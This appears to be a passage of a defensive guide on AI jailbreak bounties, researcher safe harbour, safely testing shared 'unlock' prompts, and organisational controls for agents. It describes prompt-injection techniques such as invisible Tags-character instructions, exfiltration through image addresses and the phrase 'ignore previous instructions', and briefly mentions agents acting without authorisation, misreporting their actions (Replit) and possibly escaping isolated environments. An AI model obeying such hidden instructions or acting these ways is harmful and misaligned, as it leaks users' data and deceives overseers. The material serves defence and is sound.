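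When the export controls on Fable 5 ended, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would launch a HackerOne programme for the model. Security researchers can now submit possible cyber jailbreaks through the programme. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention a reward or legal protection, so testers should check the programme's terms before they start.

| Programme | What it covers | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
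| Anthropic's security bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Out of scope, but people can report them by email |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal biological threat information | In scope for accepted applicants |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme | Possible cyber jailbreaks of that model | In scope |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Hijacked agents, data leaks and ways round account controls | Out of scope, except in occasional private programmes |

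Even on systems that are in scope, Anthropic's security bounty limits researchers to the minimum needed to prove that a flaw exists. They may not attack other people's accounts or keep any data they come across, and they must report any data they see by accident. They must also wait for written confirmation from Anthropic before telling anyone else about a flaw.

### Safe harbour

Unlike a bounty, a safe harbour doesn't depend on finding something the company wants to pay for. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed one with two parts. The legal part would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's rules for reporting flaws. The technical part would protect their accounts from being suspended because of the research.

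The proposal was partly a response to the companies' own research programmes. Longpre and colleagues argued that companies could choose sympathetic researchers, and they reported a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get in. That evidence is informal, but a company might plausibly prefer testers it knows. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made the case to US policymakers, pointing out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but not yet research into AI safety.

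Companies understandably hesitate to promise never to suspend researchers, because a criminal could pose as one and gain more time to misuse the system. Longpre and colleagues accept that terms of service deter malicious users, which is why they wanted universities or nonprofits to vouch for researchers.

OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to CyberScoop's request for comment on its article about safe harbours, but their programmes suggest that they want to keep control of outside testing. OpenAI selects the members of its network of outside testers and decides what to commission from them. Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow its security bounty's rules, but only if they acted in good faith "in our sole determination". A researcher who disagreed would have little to rely on. The rules also require testers to obey all applicable laws, and a company's promise not to sue doesn't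 prevent a prosecutor from bringing charges.

The most direct attempt to adopt the idea came on 20 January 2026, when HackerOne (2026) published standard safe harbour terms for AI research. A company that adopts them agrees to:

- treat good-faith AI research as authorised
- refrain from legal action over it
- waive some restrictive terms of service
- support the researcher if someone else makes a legal claim over authorised work

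HackerOne's AI terms cover attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which older security terms often don't clearly include. HackerOne lists the 2024 memo by Klyman and colleagues among the recommendations the terms follow. HackerOne's guidance says a company shouldn't decide by itself what counts as good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. That is better for researchers than Anthropic's wording. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but customers have to opt in to the AI terms separately, and the May 2026 rules of Anthropic's security bounty don't mention those terms.

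HackerOne's terms meet more of the legal part of the 2024 proposal than the technical part. Authorisation and a partial waiver of the terms of service should make a suspension harder to justify, but HackerOne doesn't promise in its announcement that accounts will stay open. Adopting the terms doesn't widen a programme's scope either, so a company can display the safe harbour badge while leaving its chatbot off the list of systems researchers may test.

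The protection also covers only systems the company owns or controls. If a shop adopted the terms and put its customer-service bot in scope, a researcher could test the bot without fear of being sued by the shop. But the company that supplied the underlying model would have made no such promise, and could still close the account the bot runs on, which would also cut off the shop's customers from the bot.

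## How to experiment safely

Someone who only wants to see what a shared prompt does can run it somewhere that holds no private data and can't affect other people. They rarely need a bounty programme or a safe harbour. Testing this way doesn't make a jailbreak acceptable to the provider, but many unlock prompts aren't jailbreaks, and their main danger is what they might do to the person who pastes them.

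Suppose the office worker finds another prompt, which promises to unlock better spreadsheet analysis, and wants to try it on a file of 3,000 customers' names, addresses and purchases. The first few steps below take almost no effort, and after them the worker may already know whether to go ahead, without having pasted anything.

| Step | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide what the test should show | Tests that prove nothing, and endless retries | Any harm the prompt does during a well-planned test |
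| 2. Look for an official setting or documentation | Often the need to paste the prompt at all | Claims that the documentation doesn't cover |
| 3. Read the whole prompt | Plain instructions buried in the middle | Invisible or encoded text, and instructions fetched later |
| 4. Reveal hidden characters, or retype the part needed | Invisible instructions | Harmful instructions in the visible text |
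| 5. Use a separate environment | Access to the tester's real email, files and memories | Breaches of the provider's rules, and bans |
| 6. Use invented data | Exposure of real people's details | Damage done through tools |
| 7. Limit network access and spending | Most ways of sending data out, and large bills | Wrong answers, and routes that nobody has blocked |
| 8. Record the results | Claims that nobody can check later | Effects that appear after the test |
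| 9. Delete the environment | Later trouble from saved memories and forgotten keys | Data already sent out, and the provider's own copies |

None of these steps relies on the model to detect an attack, which matters because the model receives a pasted prompt as the user's own words.

### Before pasting anything

"Better analysis" is too vague to test. The worker could write ten questions with definite answers, such as which region spent most per customer, and ask each one several times with and without the prompt, since replies vary between attempts. If the assistant gets nine right without the prompt and nine or ten with it, any improvement is too small to justify a risk. Without the comparison, the worker may credit the prompt with something the assistant could already do.

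The next step is to check the settings and the provider's help pages. ChatGPT can analyse uploaded spreadsheets, for example, so the supposedly hidden ability may be an ordinary feature. It may also belong to a more expensive subscription, in which case no prompt will unlock it.

A web page can change text as someone copies it, so a worker who still wants to try the prompt should read the copied text rather than the page. Pasting it into a plain text editor first removes colours and font sizes, which makes white-on-white and tiny text readable, but it does not remove invisible characters.

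The worker can check whether each line of the prompt has anything to do with spreadsheets. A request to open a web page, search email, remember something or keep quiet about a step has no obvious place in a spreadsheet prompt, and neither does a block of characters that the worker can't read. If a line looks suspicious, it is usually sensible to give up on the whole prompt rather than delete that line, because a prompt that contains one hostile instruction may well contain another.

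Some free tools reveal invisible characters. ASCII Smuggler, from the blog Embrace The Red, decodes text written in Tags characters, one of several ways to hide an instruction. Its author describes it as quite basic and possibly buggy, so an empty result doesn't prove that a prompt has no hidden text. A character counter is cruder but works for any encoding. The worker retypes one suspicious line and compares its length with the original's. If the original is, say, 96 characters longer, it contains hidden characters.

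Retyping everything is more reliable than either method because it leaves out all invisible characters, whichever encoding the author used. It is also tedious, which encourages people to copy only the part they need. But someone who retypes a harmful visible instruction will still send it to the model.

A chatbot can help check the prompt, for example by explaining a line in a foreign language, but the model has to read the prompt to check it, so any hidden instruction could take effect. In a chat connected to the worker's mailbox, the check could cause the theft. A chat without connectors, memory or tools is a much better place to ask. Even there, "this prompt is safe" is weak evidence, because the prompt could contain a hidden instruction to give that answer.

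### Where to run it

The test needs an environment with no connectors, memories, saved logins or real files. For an ordinary chatbot, this could be a new account in a new browser profile, because an agent that controls the browser may be able to use any site where the user is logged in. For an agent that runs commands, a virtual machine is safer. It is a simulated computer inside a real one, and the user can delete it afterwards.

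A separate account protects the data in the main one, but the provider's rules still apply. If OpenAI bans the separate account, it may close the user's other accounts too.

Several simpler options offer some of the benefits of a separate environment. The settings below were current in early December 2026, but providers change them often, so it is worth checking their help pages before a test.

| Option | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
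|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat in ChatGPT, set to "Unpersonalized" | Use of memories, custom instructions and plugins | Possibly web access, which OpenAI doesn't list among the things it turns off |
| Incognito chat in Claude | Saving to history or memory and, in the newest version, running code | Whatever the user types or uploads |
| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | Live browsing, images from the web and agent mode | Memory and uploaded files |
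| Staging copy of a company's system | Effects on real customers | Any database or password that it shares with the live system |
| Open-weight model on the user's own computer, offline | Sending data over the internet | Files on that computer, if the model has tools |

The name "temporary chat" can mislead people. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat set to "Personalized" can still use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins. To prevent this, the user has to choose "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message, and can't change the setting afterwards. Neither version creates memories, but if the user saves the chat, it becomes a regular chat that ChatGPT may draw on in later conversations, and any uploaded files may go into the user's library.

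Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* describes a similar feature for Claude. In what the company calls the new Claude experience, incognito chats can't create files or run code. This makes them a reasonable place to examine a suspicious text, because most models in Graves's tests rarely obeyed invisible instructions unless they could run code to decode them. But incognito chats may be useless for the worker's real test, since spreadsheet analysis often depends on code. If the prompt fails there, the inability to run code could be the reason.

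Lockdown Mode leaves private information in the conversation but restricts the ways it can get out. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* says that ChatGPT then browses only stored copies of web pages and can't download files, although it can still work on files that the user uploads. Lockdown Mode doesn't change the memory settings, and an unpersonalized temporary chat leaves out memories but may still have web access, so it makes sense to use both.

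Lockdown Mode has gaps. It doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. On a personal account, it blocks much of what connected apps can do, but the user can switch it off for a single chat from the message box. Testing should stop if a prompt asks the user to do this. In a workspace managed by an employer, administrators turn the mode on for members, but it doesn't automatically disable every app, so an employee's account could be in Lockdown Mode and still have a mailbox connected.

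Someone who can't disconnect an app can at least restrict it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". The second, "Allow read actions", is riskier than it sounds because it lets ChatGPT read the connected account without asking, and reading data is one step in stealing it. "Always ask" is safer, but it depends on the user attending to every request, which few of the paid testers in Anthropic's August study did. Disconnecting the mailbox is therefore better.

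A staging copy is a second version of a system for trying out changes. It protects customers only if it is really separate from the live system, and SaaStr's development app wasn't. Before a test, someone should check which database the copy uses, whether it can send real emails or payments, and whose passwords it holds.

Testers can run an open-weight model on an offline computer, where a prompt can't send anything out during the test and there is no chatbot account to lose. However, the result may be a poor guide to how the prompt would behave in a commercial product. A prompt written for ChatGPT may fail on a local model, and one that seems harmless there could behave differently in an assistant with more tools. Local files are still at risk if the program around the model can read or delete documents, so in that case the tester should also use a virtual machine.

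### Invented data and canaries

The worker can test whether a prompt improves spreadsheet analysis with fifty invented customers instead of 3,000 real ones. The test file should have the same columns and the same kinds of flaws as the real one, such as missing postcodes, duplicate rows and dates in two formats, because a prompt that works on tidy data may fail on the real file. The worker should calculate the correct answers beforehand, without the assistant.

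Deleting the names from the real file is not a good substitute. A postcode, a purchase date and an unusual amount may be enough to identify someone, and a column of notes is easy to overlook. Real details can also leave the chat without any attack. OpenAI says that when web search is available, ChatGPT may use information from a conversation to write a search query.

The invented file can also contain canary data, which are unique false details that reveal a leak if they turn up elsewhere. The worker might add a customer called Odalys Brackenthwaite, with an email address created only for this test. If a message ever arrives at that address, somebody has probably obtained the file. Another kind of canary is a web link that alerts its owner when anyone opens it. The security company Thinkst offers these free under the name Canarytokens. If each test uses different canaries, the worker can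 tell which test leaked. No canary should include a real person's details or a working password.

The absence of a canary alert is only weak evidence that nobody stole the file. A thief may never contact anyone listed in it, or may wait months to do so. Alerts can also be false, because some security software opens links to check them.

Network restrictions also keep a canary from setting off an alarm, because the prompt can't send anything out. The worker can instead look for signs of an attempt by copying the whole reply into a text editor and searching it for "Brackenthwaite". The name should appear in a list of customers. If it appears inside a web address, the prompt may have tried what the cover-letter prompt did to Alice. Watching a leak happen requires a network connection and an environment with only invented data, but the worker has no reason to go that far.

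### Running the test and cleaning up

In an ordinary chat, a user can do little more to limit network access than turn on a setting like Lockdown Mode. On a virtual machine, the tester can turn off the connection or allow only the addresses the test needs.

Costs matter mainly to people who send prompts through a provider's programming interface (API), where a script can repeat a request thousands of times. OpenAI lets customers track usage by API key, so a tester can create a key for one experiment, track its charges and delete it afterwards. The company also suggests setting thresholds at, for example, 90% and 95% of a monthly budget. It describes these thresholds as a way to monitor spending, so testers shouldn't assume that reaching one will stop further charges.

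The record should include the exact prompt, its source, the date, the model and settings, and every reply, including those where the prompt failed. Copies of shared prompts often lack these details. The worker should also ask a few ordinary follow-up questions in the same chat, because some hidden instructions take effect only after a later request. The record should be kept outside the assistant because the chat will be deleted.

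When the test is over, the worker deletes the chat, the uploaded file, the browser profile and any keys. Deleting the chat doesn't immediately remove the provider's copy. The canary address should stay active for some months, since a leak may show up late.

Suppose the prompt contains nothing strange. The assistant answers eight of the ten questions correctly without it and nine with it, and the extra correct answer seems to come from a line about checking totals twice. One question is too small a difference to prove much, but the worker can rewrite that line in their own words and discard the rest, which keeps whatever benefit the prompt had without putting a stranger's text in the chat.

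Whatever the test result, whether the worker may put the real customer file into the assistant depends on the employer's rules and on what the employer has told its customers. The worker should ask before uploading anything.

### After pasting a suspicious prompt

People often read a prompt properly only after something odd has happened, such as the assistant opening an unfamiliar page or giving an empty reply. The first step is to stop the reply and send nothing more in that chat. Asking the assistant what it just did gives a hidden instruction another chance to run, and the answer may be wrong, as Lemkin found with Replit's agent.

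Next, the worker should cut off the agent's access before investigating, because the agent may keep working in the background while the worker looks through folders. OpenAI's help page on permissions warns that changing an app's permission doesn't disconnect it, so the worker has to disconnect the account in ChatGPT's settings. The worker should also check the email provider's list of connected apps.

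The worker should then save a copy of the prompt and the conversation for whoever investigates, and check for anything the assistant left behind. This includes messages in the mailbox's sent, draft and deleted folders, new forwarding rules, and files in cloud storage that have recently become public through a link. An empty sent folder doesn't prove that no data got out, because the assistant can also send data in the address of an image, without sending an email.

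According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary of what ChatGPT remembers can omit details, so the worker should also check the custom instructions and, where the list is available, the saved memories. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat, so the worker has to delete both. The option "Don't mention this again" deletes neither. Turning memory off isn't enough either, because if the worker turns it back on later, ChatGPT may create new memories from any remaining chats.

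The passwords most at risk are those the assistant could have read, which may not include the chatbot password. If a colleague emailed the worker a login for the customer database, that login needs changing first. OpenAI also advises deleting any API keys that may have leaked and logging out of all sessions, which can take up to 30 minutes. Someone who suspects an intruder should reset the password before turning on multi-factor authentication (a second check at login), because turning it on doesn't end sessions that are already open. If the prompt led anyone to run a command or install a program, they should make these changes from a different device, as malicious software could record the new passwords.

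If the assistant could access work data, the employer needs to know that day. Under UK and EU data protection law, an organisation usually has 72 hours to tell the regulator after learning of a reportable breach. The worker may be embarrassed about pasting an unlock prompt, but the prompt will probably be in the logs anyway, and waiting to report it will be harder to excuse.

The worker should also tell the provider and the forum's moderators. The moderators only need a link to the original post, and reposting the text to warn people could spread it further. The provider may want the full prompt, and OpenAI's safety bounty may pay for it if the attack works reliably. But the worker shouldn't run it again on a live account to test its reliability.

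### For people who want to test safeguards

The procedure above is not meant for people trying to defeat a safeguard. They need a target whose owner has agreed to the attempt, such as one in a public competition. In Gandalf, a browser game that the security company Lakera launched in 2023, players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. HackAPrompt and Gray Swan have run larger contests, some with prize money. Players can try as many attacks as the rules allow without risking a chatbot account they use for anything else.

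A contest's permission covers only the systems the organisers supply. Using a winning technique on a similar commercial product may still break that product's rules. People who want to test the product should apply to an authorised programme, such as Anthropic's model safety bounty, and read its terms before sending any prompts.

### Advice for organisations

Official guidance assumes that an AI system will sometimes be fooled and focuses on limiting what it can do when that happens. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK helped to write, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to sensitive data. By that standard, an assistant that can read every email an employee has exchanged with customers has too much access.

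One example in the guidance shows how this can go wrong without a sophisticated attack. A company lets an agent install software updates and gives it wide permission to change files. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. An employee could accidentally cause the same damage by pasting in a prompt, if the agent has more access than the employee does. The agencies therefore advise giving each agent only the access its task requires and no ability to change logs.

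A model handling someone's text should have no more privileges than that person, according to a rule David C repeats from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule works well for an email from a stranger but less well for a forum prompt that an employee pastes in, because the software receives only the employee's message and can't identify who wrote it. An organisation can get close to the rule by giving staff a test account, with invented records and no connectors, for prompts they have found elsewhere. Staff then also have less reason to experiment on the live system.

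David C warns against relying on filters that block known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction. He suggests logging what the model reads, writes and does. Attackers usually need several attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may be the first visible sign of an attack.

In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice for organisations that run agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the centre recommends running higher-risk agents in isolated environments, blocking network connections by default where possible and using login credentials that soon expire. It also says staff should be able to halt an agent immediately. The centre warns that an agent may find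 weaknesses in its isolated environment and escape, which is a good reason not to keep valuable data there.

Many companies rely on human approval for risky actions. The joint guidance says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, such as sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. It seems best to keep that list short so that the people approving requests keep reading them.

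OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, again put prompt injection first in its 2026 list for applications built on language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten based on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible, but the low count would also be consistent with specialists overrating the danger.

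Limiting a model's access makes sense whoever is right about that. "Excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), says expert opinion and the incident data agree most clearly on this risk. Removing unnecessary tools also limits the damage from ordinary mistakes, like the one in which Summer Yue lost some of her email.

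NIST has been adapting its general cybersecurity framework to AI and released a preliminary draft in December 2025, according to the National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026). An organisation that already follows the framework may find it easier to add AI to its existing procedures, as the joint guidance recommends, than to write separate ones.

Some protection comes from settings. OpenAI lets organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise stop people from connecting work accounts to a personal ChatGPT workspace. The restriction covers only certain apps and doesn't end existing connections, so administrators still have to look for those. They won't find everything, so organisations also rely heavily on employees to report quickly when they've pasted something they shouldn't have. Employees are more likely to do that if the organisation has told them whom to call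 and promised not to punish honest mistakes.
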